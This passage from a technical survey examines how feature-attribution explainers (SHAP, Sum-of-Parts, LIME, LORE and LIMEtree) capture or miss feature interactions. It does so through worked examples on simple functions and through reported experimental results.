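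Comparing the lists would still expose AND, as in the previous section, but it can miss other interactions. Suppose two features each take the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the case to be explained is (0,0). Add 1 to the model's output at (1,1) and (2,2), and subtract 1 at (1,2) and (2,1). This adds an interaction, but the model's average output for each value of either feature stays the same, as do its outputs wherever one feature is 0. Every list in the trace therefore stays the same, so the change cannot be detected from the trace. Enouen and Liu state a corresponding theorem that Faith-Shap, which also scores groups of up to k features, succeeds exactly when there are no interactions among more than k features.

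They also argue that the tests of Bilodeau and colleagues are easy for SHAP, because each test changes one feature and the trace covers such changes. This is right for additive models but not for others. For example, suppose a model computes x1(6x2 − 5) from independent binary features. When x2 is 1, switching x1 on raises the output by 1, but x1's Shapley value falls by ½, because the change in the score gives equal weight to this effect and to x1's average effect, which is −2. Someone who followed the plotted scores would change x1 in the wrong direction. Adding up the complete lists of scores before and after the change would give the right answer, since each total is the output minus its average, but anyone who can compute those lists can run the model instead.

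The theorem suggests a practical check. Train a generalized additive model (GAM), which is a sum of one-feature curves, on the same data as the black box or on the black box's predictions. If the GAM does as well, Enouen and Liu consider Shapley values generally trustworthy for that data set. If it does worse, they advise caution. Their results were:

| Task | Measure | Black box | One-feature GAM | GAM with larger terms |
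|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species in photographs | accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird families in photographs | accuracy | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |
| Tree species on a plot of land | accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Hourly demand for rental bikes | normalized error | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |

For the birds, the black box was ResNet-50, an image network that had to tell apart 200 species or 37 families. The one-feature GAM was a version of the same network in which each image patch contributes separately. It was about half as accurate as ResNet-50 on species. Letting the network combine blocks of 2×2 patches raised species accuracy to 45.8%, but blocks of 3×3 added only one more percentage point. The remaining gap must come from interactions between distant patches, higher-order interactions, or shortcomings in how the GAMs were built and trained.

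On the two tabular datasets, a modest number of multi-feature terms closed the gap. The bike model needed 20 terms of up to three features, including the combination of hour and working day, since commuters ride at different times from weekend cyclists. For the tree data, Enouen and Liu stress that elevation and soil type carry overlapping information. But overlap alone cannot explain the eight-point gap, because a GAM can represent any additive function, no matter how strongly its features correlate.

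A model without interactions can fail the check if the GAM is badly trained. The size of the gap does not measure how misleading any particular score is. Passing the check is not conclusive either, because two equally accurate models can make different predictions on individual cases. It is therefore safer to compare the GAM's predictions with the black box's than to compare their accuracies.

The theorem assumes that SHAP replaces absent features with values that fit the remaining ones. Under that rule, when features are correlated, GAMs can represent more functions than SHAP can recover. For example, a GAM fits SUM perfectly, but if the features agree in 90% of cases, SHAP gives x1 a score of 0.25 at (1,1) and 0.45 at (1,0), although x1 contributes the same amount to the function at both points. Random replacement would give 0.25 at both points, but it also tests the black box on rare combinations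 of features, where a GAM that matches the black box on real data may not match it at all.

*INSTASHAP* uses the connection between SHAP and GAMs to compute Shapley values. It trains a GAM on inputs with some features masked, in a way that makes the GAM's terms pure. Dividing each term among its features then gives the Shapley values directly. In tests on artificial data with ten features, the method approximated the Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP, a network trained to predict them without the additive structure.

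### Predicting the output for a subset of features

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) examines how well scores predict the change in a model's output when only some features are present. The test starts from an input of zeros and restores a subset of the features to their actual values. The *insertion error* for that subset is the absolute difference between the actual change in output and the sum of the subset's scores. The total insertion error is the sum of the errors for all subsets.

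For two features, the lowest total error a list can achieve is the size of the pair term. At (1,1), this minimum is 0 for SUM, 1 for AND, 1 for OR and 2 for XOR. For the error to be zero, each score would have to equal the effect of adding its feature alone, and the two scores would have to sum to the joint effect. The pair term is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the two separate effects. Shapley values achieve the minimum in all four cases.

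With more features, a list of zeros can have a lower total error than Shapley values, even though the zeros give no information and the Shapley values divide the output fairly. For example, a product of d binary features is 1 only when all of them are 1. A list of zeros is then correct for every subset except the full set, so its total error is 1. Shapley values of 1/d each are correct only for the full and empty sets, and their total error is 2^(d−1) − 1, or 511 for ten features.

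No list of scores predicts a sum of two products well in total. In this example, the features are divided into three equally large sets, A, B and C, and the model adds the product of all the features in A and B to the product of all the features in B and C. The smallest case is x1x2 + x2x3. The table gives its output at (1,1,1) when only some features are present, followed by the predictions of three explanations.

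| Features present | Output | Scores 0, 1, 0 | Shapley values ½, 1, ½ | Scores of 1 for {x1, x2} and {x2, x3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 | 1½ | 1 |
| x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 1½ | 1 |
| x1, x3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total error** | | 2 | 4 | 0 |

No list of three scores has a total error below 2. To find such minimums, You and colleagues write the problem as a linear program, which minimizes a sum under linear constraints. Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and any valid solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Their theorem gives this lower bound for the sum of two products, but not how fast it grows with the number of features. They computed the bound for up to 20 features, fitted an exponential curve to the results, and conjectured that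 the growth is exponential.

A second difference is enough to prove the growth for this function. For any proper subset T of C, the function outputs 0 on T alone, 0 on T with A, 0 on T with B, and 1 on T with both, so the second difference of the outputs is 1. The corresponding sums of scores have a second difference of 0, whatever the scores are, so the errors on the four sets must add up to at least 1. There are 2^(d/3) − 1 choices of T, and no set occurs twice, so the total error is at least 2^(d/3) − 1.

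The number of subsets grows much faster than the total error, so the average error per subset shrinks. With 18 features, a list of zeros has a total error of 128 across 262,144 subsets. The model outputs 0 for almost all subsets, so predicting 0 is nearly always right.

The results for *deletion* are more serious. The deletion error compares the sum of a subset's scores with the drop in output when that subset is removed from the full input. For a single product, removing any non-empty subset lowers the output by 1. For the error to be zero, the scores in every such subset would have to add up to 1, which is impossible with two or more features. The curve that You and colleagues fitted to their computed minimums gives a total error of about 185,000 over all subsets of 20 features, an average of 0.18 per subset for a function that only ranges from 0 to 1. Exponential growth of the total error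 is a conjecture here too.

The theorem in You et al. is too weak to support their conclusion that networks which add up one contribution per feature cannot perform well when features are correlated. Its proof involves no data distribution, and the scores fail because of the interactions in the products. The networks they define may also weight each feature by a number that depends on the whole input, so such a network can output the right total for every input and still have large errors on subsets.

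Scores for groups remove the error, as the last column of the table shows. A group's score is added only once all of its members have been inserted, and is removed as soon as one of them is deleted. The paper proves that a polynomial whose terms involve m different groups of features needs at most m group scores to bring both errors to zero. With a baseline of zeros, these scores are the pure terms of the model. AND needs one group score, while OR and XOR each need three, one for each feature and one for the pair. A model with d features can need as many as 2^d − 1 group scores, so the approach is only practical if a few groups account for most of the output.

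The system that You and colleagues built, also called Sum-of-Parts, learns the groups. One module selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of an image's patches or a text's tokens (words or pieces of words). An existing network makes a prediction from each group alone, and a second module assigns each prediction a weight. The final answer is the weighted sum of these predictions.

On ImageNet-S, a set of labelled photographs, the system misclassified 26.7% of the images, while the original network, which sees the whole image at once, misclassified 9.7%. On MultiRC, a set of questions about short texts, the system's error rate was 36.6% and the original network's was 31.8%. The best competing methods that also predict from groups had error rates of 30.6% on the images and 36.6% on the texts. The 30.6% came from Shapley values, which the researchers had converted into a single group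 containing the highest-scoring fifth of the patches. The comparison therefore does not separate the quality of the scores from the number of groups.

A more direct test varied the number of groups. Moving from two groups to five lowered the error on images by six percentage points, and adding more made little difference. The remaining gap to the original network suggests that much of the information that network uses is lost when it receives only a fifth of the image at a time. A reader of such an explanation knows exactly how the group predictions add up to the answer, but not how the patches within a group combine or why the system chose those groups. The choice does not appear to reveal the answer by itself, since a classifier given only the positions of the chosen patches did no better than chance.

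### Worst cases and narrower questions

These proofs allow for models that nobody would train. For example, a network's output could have a narrow bump around one applicant's income, but a bank that knows its model is smooth can rule that out.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study how an explanation's informativeness depends on what the reader already knows about the model. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of outputs that the prediction alone would allow. This standard is lenient, since excluding a single pattern with any positive probability is enough. Even so, when tree depth is unlimited, Shapley values with random replacement fail it for every decision tree and almost every input.

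A list of scores depends only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained case. When features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such an input. A deep enough tree can therefore use tiny leaves to produce any outputs on the sample without changing the list. The same holds for additive models built from deep trees, so the failure can occur without interactions. Providing any finite number of lists does not help.

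Limiting a tree's depth reverses the result. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so a large enough sample uses them all, and the list then restricts what the tree can do. Someone who knows that a model is simple can therefore learn from a list that would be uninformative for an unrestricted model, though the theorem does not establish how much they learn at a given depth. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about the model's robustness or stability to explanations. They see little harm in uninformative lists for debugging or exploring data, but consider them a problem in legal and safety-critical settings, where recipients need to rely on the conclusions.

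A list of scores can also be used to test whether a feature matters to a prediction at all, a more modest goal than predicting how the model will behave. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) connects Shapley values for binary classifiers to statistical tests of whether the model's response depends on a feature. A small p-value from such a test is evidence against the feature being irrelevant. The paper proves that the Shapley value sets an upper limit on the expected p-value of an overall test. Because this is only an upper limit, it can support the claim that a feature matters but not that it doesn't.

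## Local linear fits

A linear formula also gives each feature one number. The number is a slope: the change in the output when the feature goes up by one. No linear formula fits a complex model everywhere, but one may fit well around a single input. A widely used method for finding such a formula is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*

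### How LIME works

LIME treats an input as a set of parts, such as words or image patches, that are either present or absent. It then takes four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed. Removing a word means deleting it, and removing a patch means greying it out.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
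4. It picks a limited number of parts, say ten, and finds the linear formula in those parts that has the smallest weighted squared error.

The reader sees the slopes, usually as a bar chart. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. Sneezing and headache have positive slopes, and the absence of fatigue has a negative one. For data in tables, LIME's standard software divides each numerical feature's values into four ranges and counts the feature as present when a copy's value falls in the same range as the original's.

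With two parts, only four different copies are possible. If they have equal weights, the fits at (1,1) are:

| Function | Intercept | Slope of each feature | R² | Prediction at (1,1) | Output at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | −¼ | ½ | 2/3 | ¾ | 1 |
| OR | ¼ | ½ | 2/3 | 1¼ | 1 |
| XOR | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |

R² is the share of variance in the model's outputs that the formula reproduces. Each slope is the average of a feature's effects with the other feature off and on. For AND these effects are 0 and 1, for OR they are 1 and 0, and for SUM both are ½, so all three have the same slopes. The intercepts differ, but the additive model ½x1 + ½x2 − ¼ has the same intercept as AND.

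The interaction appears only in the fit's errors. AND's formula is ¼ too low at (0,0) and (1,1) and ¼ too high at the other two points, and OR's errors are the reverse. No linear formula has a smaller maximum error. A linear formula's second difference is zero, so the second difference of its errors must equal that of the function, and at least one of the four errors must be at least a quarter of that amount in magnitude.

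Longer texts follow the same pattern. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derived the slopes for models that output 1 when every word in some set is present and 0 otherwise. In a long text with nearly equal weights, each word's slope is about 1 for a set of one, ½ for a set of two and 0.3 for a set of three. They also examined a decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or contains both "about" and "everything". Under the same conditions, their formulas give "food" a slope of about 0.7, the other two words about 0.2 each, and the rest of the review almost nothing. LIME identifies the right words, which Mardaoui and Garreau count as a success. But an additive model with those three slopes would get the same explanation, so the reader can't tell that "about" matters only when "everything" is also present.

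### Reading the misfit

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the faithfulness of each explanation and showing it to the user. This would help for the small functions, since R² separates SUM from AND and OR. R² doesn't separate AND from OR, but the linear fit's prediction at the explained input does, because it is below the model's output for AND and above it for OR. With many features, the gap between the prediction and the output mixes all the interactions together.

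Curvature can also lower R². Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network on x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. The network has only one input feature, so it cannot contain feature interactions, yet the best linear fit to the network had an R² of about −0.01. Words and patches that are only present or absent cannot have curved effects, so a poor linear fit for them indicates interactions, provided the formula includes every word or patch that matters.

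In tabular data, the two causes usually occur together. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), which proposes replacing the linear formula with a tree, reports an R² of 0.297 for standard LIME on Californian house prices. The linear formula thus leaves more than two-thirds of the variation in the model's outputs on the altered copies unexplained. R² alone doesn't measure how much of that is due to interactions.

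### The width of the neighbourhood

LIME's weights are supposed to make the fit local. In the version for tables, each changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor, w. At the default setting with ten features, w is about 0.91, and even a copy with all ten features changed has a weight of 0.41, so the fit is close to an unweighted one. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that the weights become redundant as the neighbourhood widens.

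A narrower neighbourhood changes what the slopes measure. Suppose that x1 changes the output by a when x2 is present and by b when x2 is absent. For the four copies, the slope of x1 is then:

(a + wb) / (1 + w)

With w = 1, the slope is the unweighted average of the two effects. As w approaches 0, the slope approaches a, the effect of removing x1 while keeping everything else in place. AND's slopes rise from ½ towards 1, OR's fall from ½ towards 0, XOR's fall from 0 towards −1, and SUM's stay at ½. The width of the neighbourhood determines how much of an interaction the slope includes, just as the choice between Shapley values and occlusion does for scores.

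The sign of a slope can also depend on the neighbourhood's width. If x1 lowers the output by ½ when x2 is present and raises it by 1 when x2 is absent, its slope is ¼ when the samples are weighted equally and approaches −½ as the neighbourhood narrows. Garreau and von Luxburg observed such a reversal in a model of wine quality and found it worrying because a user would draw opposite conclusions at different widths. They recommend wide neighbourhoods, which seem to avoid the problem, and consider LIME's default width satisfactory.

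For an additive function, a and b are equal, so the width has no effect. The width also has no effect in Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for additive functions of numerical features, where the slope is the feature's average contribution within its own range minus its average contribution in the other ranges. Two fits of different widths can therefore reveal an interaction that neither shows alone. The comparison needs enough copies to rule out sampling noise. It also needs moderate widths, because LIME's software penalizes large slopes, and the penalty dominates when most copies have almost no weight.

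In an additive model, the formula can give a feature with a steady upward effect a slope near zero. This happens when the software uses five ranges and the explained value lies in the middle one, because the ranges above and below cancel out. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis of a simplified LIME, found that poor settings can hide important features of a linear model. A slope of zero may therefore come from the settings rather than from an interaction that cancels out, as in XOR.

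### Linear at close range

Defenders of linear explanations can reply that the neighbourhoods above are too large. A smooth function is nearly linear within a small enough neighbourhood, so a linear fit there should be accurate. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the slopes of the fit approach the model's *gradient*, the list of its rates of change at the input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, occlusion and plain gradients, all fit a linear formula to the model and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error.

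The product x1x2 shows what the argument leaves out. Its gradient is (x2, x1), so at (2,3) the slopes are 3 and 2. The table compares the actual change in output with the linear prediction when both features increase by the same amount.

| Increase in each feature | Actual change | Predicted change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 24 | 15 | 9 |

The error is the product of the two increases, which is exactly the second difference. As the increases get smaller, the error shrinks faster than the predicted change, so the fit looks excellent in a small neighbourhood. If the copies are normally distributed around (2,3), R² is 0.999 for a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.93 for 1 and 0.34 for 5. The additive function 3x1 + 2x2 − 6 has the same output and slopes at (2,3), so a high R² at a small standard deviation does not mean that the features hardly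 interact.

A linear fit over a small neighbourhood can have a small error and still explain none of the variation in the output. At (0,0), for example, both slopes of x1x2 are zero, so only the interaction remains. The error shrinks with the neighbourhood, but the variation in the output shrinks equally fast, so R² is 0 at every width.

Han and colleagues prove that, however accurate a linear formula is in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least the smallest worst-case error that any linear formula could achieve over all inputs. For AND on its four points, this lower bound is ¼. They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood.

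How much a gradient reveals about other inputs depends on what the reader already knows about the model. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative, in their sense, if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can curve away from the linear prediction as soon as the input changes. Gradients become informative if the reader knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small. The standard error bound for linear approximations shows why. If a function's gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, the linear prediction at distance r is wrong by at most ½Mr². For x1x2, M is 1, and increasing both features by 1 covers a distance of √2, so the bound is 1, which is the actual error in the table. Publishing M with the slopes would let readers calculate how far from the input they can rely on them.

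Comparing local linear fits at several points can show interactions that a single fit cannot. For x1x2, the slope of x1 is 3 at (2,3) and 4 at (2,4). Only x2 has changed, so the features interact. For a function such as x1², the slope of x1 changes with x1 itself, which indicates curvature. *Linear Iterative Feature Embedding* (2021) uses this idea on neural networks with one hidden layer, which consist of many linear pieces. It collects each feature's slope from all the pieces and plots a smooth curve of the slope against the feature's own value to find curvature. It then removes this curve from the slopes and plots the remainder against each of the other features to find interactions.

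The procedure can miss higher-order interactions. For the function x1x2x3, the slope with respect to x1 is x2x3. If x2 and x3 are independent and each averages zero, this slope averages zero at every value of x2 and at every value of x3, so both curves are flat.

### Steps and words

The argument from smoothness does not apply to models that change in steps. A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf and jumps at the boundaries, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For example, if a tree outputs 1 when x1 and x2 both exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise, a linear fit around (0.9, 0.9) gives both features a slope of zero when the neighbourhood's radius is below 0.4. With a wider neighbourhood, the slopes depend on how much of it lies beyond the jumps.

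The slopes can also reflect jumps away from the input being explained. At (1,0), switching x1 off leaves AND's output at 0, yet the equal-weight fit gives x1 a slope of ½, because x1 matters in the copies where x2 is on. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same artifact when they applied LIME to a tree that predicts a high value in one small region. LIME gave a feature a large slope at inputs far from that region, where the tree was flat, as long as the feature's own value fell within the range the region covers. They expect the problem to be less visible with many features, because such matches are rarer.

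When the features are words, the smallest possible change is removing one, so a neighbourhood cannot shrink indefinitely. Han and colleagues note that their analysis of gradients does not extend to such inputs. The smallest neighbourhood contains the original text and the copies with one word missing. A linear formula fits these texts perfectly for any model, because each slope has to match only one copy. For AND at (1,1), the formula x1 + x2 − 1 has an R² of 1 on the three texts, but when both words are missing it predicts −1 and the actual output is 0. Perfect fidelity on this neighbourhood is therefore not evidence that the words act separately.

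Greying out an image patch is also a large change. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that the gradient at the original image can be a poor basis for a linear approximation of a complicated model, because the output can vary along the path from the image to its blanked-out version. For example, the gradient of the product x1x2 is (0,0) at the input (0,0) and (1,1) at the input (1,1). Its average along the straight path between these inputs is (½, ½), the same as the equal-weight slopes for AND.

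### Adding products and bends

Adding the product x1x2 to the surrogate solves the problem for two binary features. The formula then has four coefficients and fits all four points exactly. The product's coefficient is the second difference, which is different for each of the four functions. But the slopes for x1 and x2 now describe each feature's effect when the other is absent, so both slopes for AND fall from ½ to 0. The number of products is also a problem, since an image with 30 patches has 435 pairs.

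*Can I Trust You More?*, by Tsang and colleagues, describes Mahé, an early attempt to handle both difficulties. Mahé trains a small neural network on the altered copies and searches the network's weights for groups of features that interact. It then keeps the slopes of the linear fit fixed and trains extra terms for those groups on the remaining errors. For AND with equal weights, such a term would be ¼ at (1,1), the same as the pure pair term under random replacement.

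For a network that rates the sentiment of film reviews, the mean squared error fell from 0.101 with the linear formula to 0.056 with one interaction and 0.024 with all the interactions Mahé selected. For an image classifier, it fell from 0.25 to 0.22 and then 0.16. These averages cover only inputs where Mahé found interactions, which were at least 80% of those tested. For the sentence "the film is really not so much bad as bland", R² was 0.621 with the linear formula, 0.751 with a term for "not" and "bad", and 0.916 with a further term that also included "bland".

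Tsang and colleagues also asked people to choose between explanations of 40 predictions, with five people judging each one. The majority preferred the version with an interaction in 65% of cases. This measures which explanation people liked, not whether they could use it to predict the model's behaviour.

A surrogate can also use a curve for each feature instead of a slope. This removes errors due to curvature but still leaves out interactions. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) describe HF-LIME, a system that includes interactions as well. It uses *hinge functions*, which are zero up to some value of a feature and rise in a straight line after it. Sums of hinges approximate curves, and products of hinges represent interactions. A setting limits how many features a product can combine.

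HF-LIME also samples differently from LIME. It draws copies directly from the neighbourhood, while LIME draws them widely and then gives distant ones less weight. LEMON, an earlier method, uses the same sampling as HF-LIME but with a linear formula, which makes it a useful comparison. The table gives the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) in predicted probabilities at LIME's default width.

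| Data and model | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, neural network | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |

Over five data sets, three kinds of model and six widths, LEMON's error was on average 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower. Most of the improvement thus came from changing the sampling, not the form of explanation. This is especially clear on the breast-cancer data, where LIME's error was 0.985 and LEMON's was 0.228, although both surrogates are linear. A surrogate that always returned ½ would have an error of at most 0.5, so LIME's was less accurate than a constant. The test copies came from the same distribution as the training copies of LEMON and HF-LIME, which gives both an advantage over LIME.

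HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's, which is better evidence of what a linear formula misses. Shrestha and colleagues did not compare hinges alone with products of hinges, so the gain could come from curvature, interactions or both. HF-LIME adds up the terms that involve the same feature or the same combination of features. Readers can see an interaction if the combination has its own entry, but not if they get only a total for each feature.

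### Testing the fit

A surrogate's slopes are hard to check, because nobody knows the right explanation of an ordinary black box. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, therefore built 2,000 artificial models, such as x1 + exp(x4) + log(x1x4) + x4/x1, from known terms. They tested LIME, SHAP and three other explainers that give one score per feature. If a model had a term that combined two features, they compared it with the sum of the two features' scores, so an explainer could divide an interaction in any way without penalty. Even so, the errors of all five explainers grew with the number of features and with the number and order of interactions.

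SHAP did best by far. On models of Boston house prices, its error was 0.001, while LIME's was 0.709 on a generalized additive model and 0.182 on a neural network. The error is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions are proportional. But the scoring favoured SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer added the true average contribution of each term to SHAP's scores, which requires knowing the model's structure. For LIME, they multiplied each slope by the feature's value, which gives the wrong contribution for a curve even if the slope is exact. For example, at x = 3, the function x² contributes 9, but its slope times x is 18. The finding that errors grew with the number of interactions is therefore stronger evidence than the ranking of the methods.

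They also checked whether explainers that predicted a model's output accurately gave more faithful contributions. The rank correlation between accuracy and faithfulness ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, depending on the data and the model, so accurate predictions did not guarantee faithful contributions.

Fidelity depends on where one measures it. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 inputs where the network was almost undecided. Around each input, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate, which is linear in the log-odds, to 3,000 random copies and tested it on 4,500 new ones. *Skill* in the table is the reduction in squared error compared with a constant prediction, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the constant.

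| Distance from the explained input | Share of test copies | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogates fitted worst in the region they were supposed to explain. At the explained inputs, their predictions differed from the network's probability by 0.19 on average. The overall score barely reflects this because fewer than one in twenty copies fell close to the input. Burger chose inputs near the decision boundary, where the network's output changes fastest, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere.

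In a second experiment, Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest trained on census data. Independently shuffling the columns of the copies, which breaks the links between features, changed the feature with the largest slope in 16% to 20% of cases. Just drawing a new sample changed it in 8% of cases. The surrogates' error on real people similar to the one in question stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 despite the shuffling.

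LIME's own sampling made a much larger difference. Its top feature differed in 90% of cases from that of the reference method, which resampled real people with similar characteristics. LIME's error was 0.0172. An anomaly detector flagged 36% of LIME's copies as unusual, compared with 4% for the reference method. Burger points out that linear fits to different samples can describe different aspects of a model's behaviour when the model contains curvature or interactions, and that neither set of slopes is necessarily wrong. Correlated features could have the same effect even in an additive model, because a surrogate can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy on real cases.

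## Local decision trees and rules

A *decision tree* can show an effect that depends on another feature, which a linear formula cannot do because it gives each feature a single slope. The tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, and gives the same output to all inputs that end up in the same group, or *leaf*. The answer to one question determines which question comes next, so a feature can matter in one branch and not in another.

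### The trees of the four functions

A tree for AND tests x1 first. If x1 is off, the output is 0. If x1 is on, the tree tests x2 and outputs 1 if x2 is on and 0 if it is off, which makes three leaves. OR also needs three leaves, but its tree tests x2 only when x1 is off. SUM and XOR need four leaves because x2 changes their output in both branches.

| Function | Leaves | Effect of x2 when x1 is off | Effect of x2 when x1 is on |
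|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | 4 | +½ | +½ |
| AND | 3 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 3 | +1 | 0 |
| XOR | 4 | +1 | −1 |

Subtracting the second-to-last column from the last gives the second difference, so a reader of an exact tree can work out the interaction's size and sign. A tree can represent an interaction of any order up to its depth, the number of questions on its longest path. The product of ten binary features is a ten-way interaction, yet its tree needs only 11 leaves. This capacity is also why researchers use boosted trees to search for interactions in language models.

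The values in a tree's leaves are stronger evidence of interaction than its shape, because nested questions don't prove that features interact. The trees for SUM and XOR have the same questions in the same order, although SUM has no interaction and XOR has the largest of the four.

A split missing from one branch doesn't prove an interaction either, unless the tree is exact. If we allow only three leaves for SUM, the best tree splits on x1 and then on x2 in only one branch. Its leaves might be ¼ when x1 is off, and ½ or 1 when x1 is on. This tree has an R² of 0.75, and it looks as if x2 matters only in combination with x1, as in the tree for AND.

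### How LORE builds and reads a tree

LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), which Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, explains a single yes-or-no decision in four steps:

1. It generates about 1,000 artificial inputs. A genetic algorithm starts with copies of the original input, mixes and randomly changes their features over ten generations, and favours versions that stay close to the original. It aims for one half with the same decision from the model and one half with the opposite decision.
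2. It fits a decision tree to the model's decisions on these inputs.
3. It follows the original input through the tree and turns the answers along its path into a rule.
4. It finds the paths that lead to the opposite decision and reports those that require the fewest changes, as *counterfactual rules*.

In one of the paper's examples, a model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. Under the rule, clerks aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900 are refused. Four paths in the tree lead to a loan. LORE reports the two that require a single change, either an income above 900 or a different job, and drops the two that require two changes.

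The dropped paths contain an interaction. Clerks aged 25 or under need an income above 900, but older clerks need more than 1,500, so a clerk with an income of 1,200 would get the loan at 25 but not at 26. An applicant who sees only the rule and the two counterfactuals cannot tell that the income threshold depends on age.

Counterfactual rules can still reveal some interactions. At (1,1), switching off either feature reverses the decision for AND, while the only counterfactual rule for OR requires both features to be off. Because LORE keeps only the rules with the fewest changes, if a rule requires two changes, neither change alone reverses the decision, at least in the tree. The features therefore interact in the decision, though not necessarily in the underlying score.

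Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three kinds of model and three data sets about people's incomes, credit and risk of reoffending. At the explained inputs, LORE's trees agreed with the models in 90% to 100% of cases. They did so more often than LIME's linear formulas in six of the nine combinations of model and data set, even though LIME was allowed its best number of features each time. A single tree for all the test cases did worse. On the reoffending data, it was 12 levels deep and agreed with the models in 90% of cases, compared with 94% for local trees that averaged fewer than five levels.

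The counterfactual rules were much less reliable. Changing inputs as the rules prescribed reversed the model's decision only about 59% of the time. The rules describe the tree, which can mispredict the model's decision just across the decision boundary even when it predicts the decision on the original input correctly.

### LIMEtree and its user study

*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) replaces LIME's linear formula with a regression tree, which predicts numbers instead of decisions. The reason is visible in one of its examples, a photograph of an Eskimo dog in which LIME gave two neighbouring segments the largest slopes, about 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first segment visible, the network's probability for "Eskimo dog" was 77%. Revealing the second as well raised it to 81%, far less than its slope suggests. The two segments largely substitute for each other, as the features of OR do.

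Like LIME, LIMEtree hides segments at random, but it fits one tree to the network's probabilities for several classes. For a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, a tree of depth two first splits on whether the main segment of the ball is visible. If it is, the tree then splits on a neighbouring segment that contains the ball's white stripe. When the stripe is hidden, "Labrador" is almost as likely as "tennis ball". If the main segment is hidden, the second split is on a segment of the dog's face, which separates "Labrador" from "golden retriever".

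An image with d segments has 2^d versions, depending on which segments are hidden. A tree with one leaf for each version reproduces the network's predictions exactly on all of them, but ten segments already require 1,024 leaves. People are unlikely to read such a tree as a whole, so Sokol and Flach want them to query it, for example to find out what the network would predict without the ball.

For smaller trees, they suggest replacing the value in each leaf with the network's actual output for the least altered image in that leaf. This makes the tree exact for one image per leaf but less accurate for the other images. Over all versions of 100 photographs, the weighted squared error for the network's top class was 0.034 for LIME, 0.007 for the ordinary tree and 0.014 for the tree with replaced leaf values.

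Sokol and Flach also ran a pilot study with eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning. Each participant saw an image divided into three segments with one object in each, for example a cat, a dog and a ball. Each object had two possible labels. LIME explained the six labels in six separate charts, while LIMEtree used a single tree of depth three, which came with a short tutorial. For each method, participants answered six questions about whether one object's presence raised, lowered or did not affect the network's confidence in another. They saw the methods in random order, after first answering similar questions by intuition.

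Participants answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME, whichever they saw first. They all rated LIMEtree difficult or very difficult to use and LIME easy or very easy. Sokol and Flach conclude that LIME made people overconfident. With 48 answers per method, LIMEtree's advantage is only suggestive. The questions were about the effect of one object at a time, so the study did not test whether people can recognize an interaction in a tree.

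### When a tree becomes a list again

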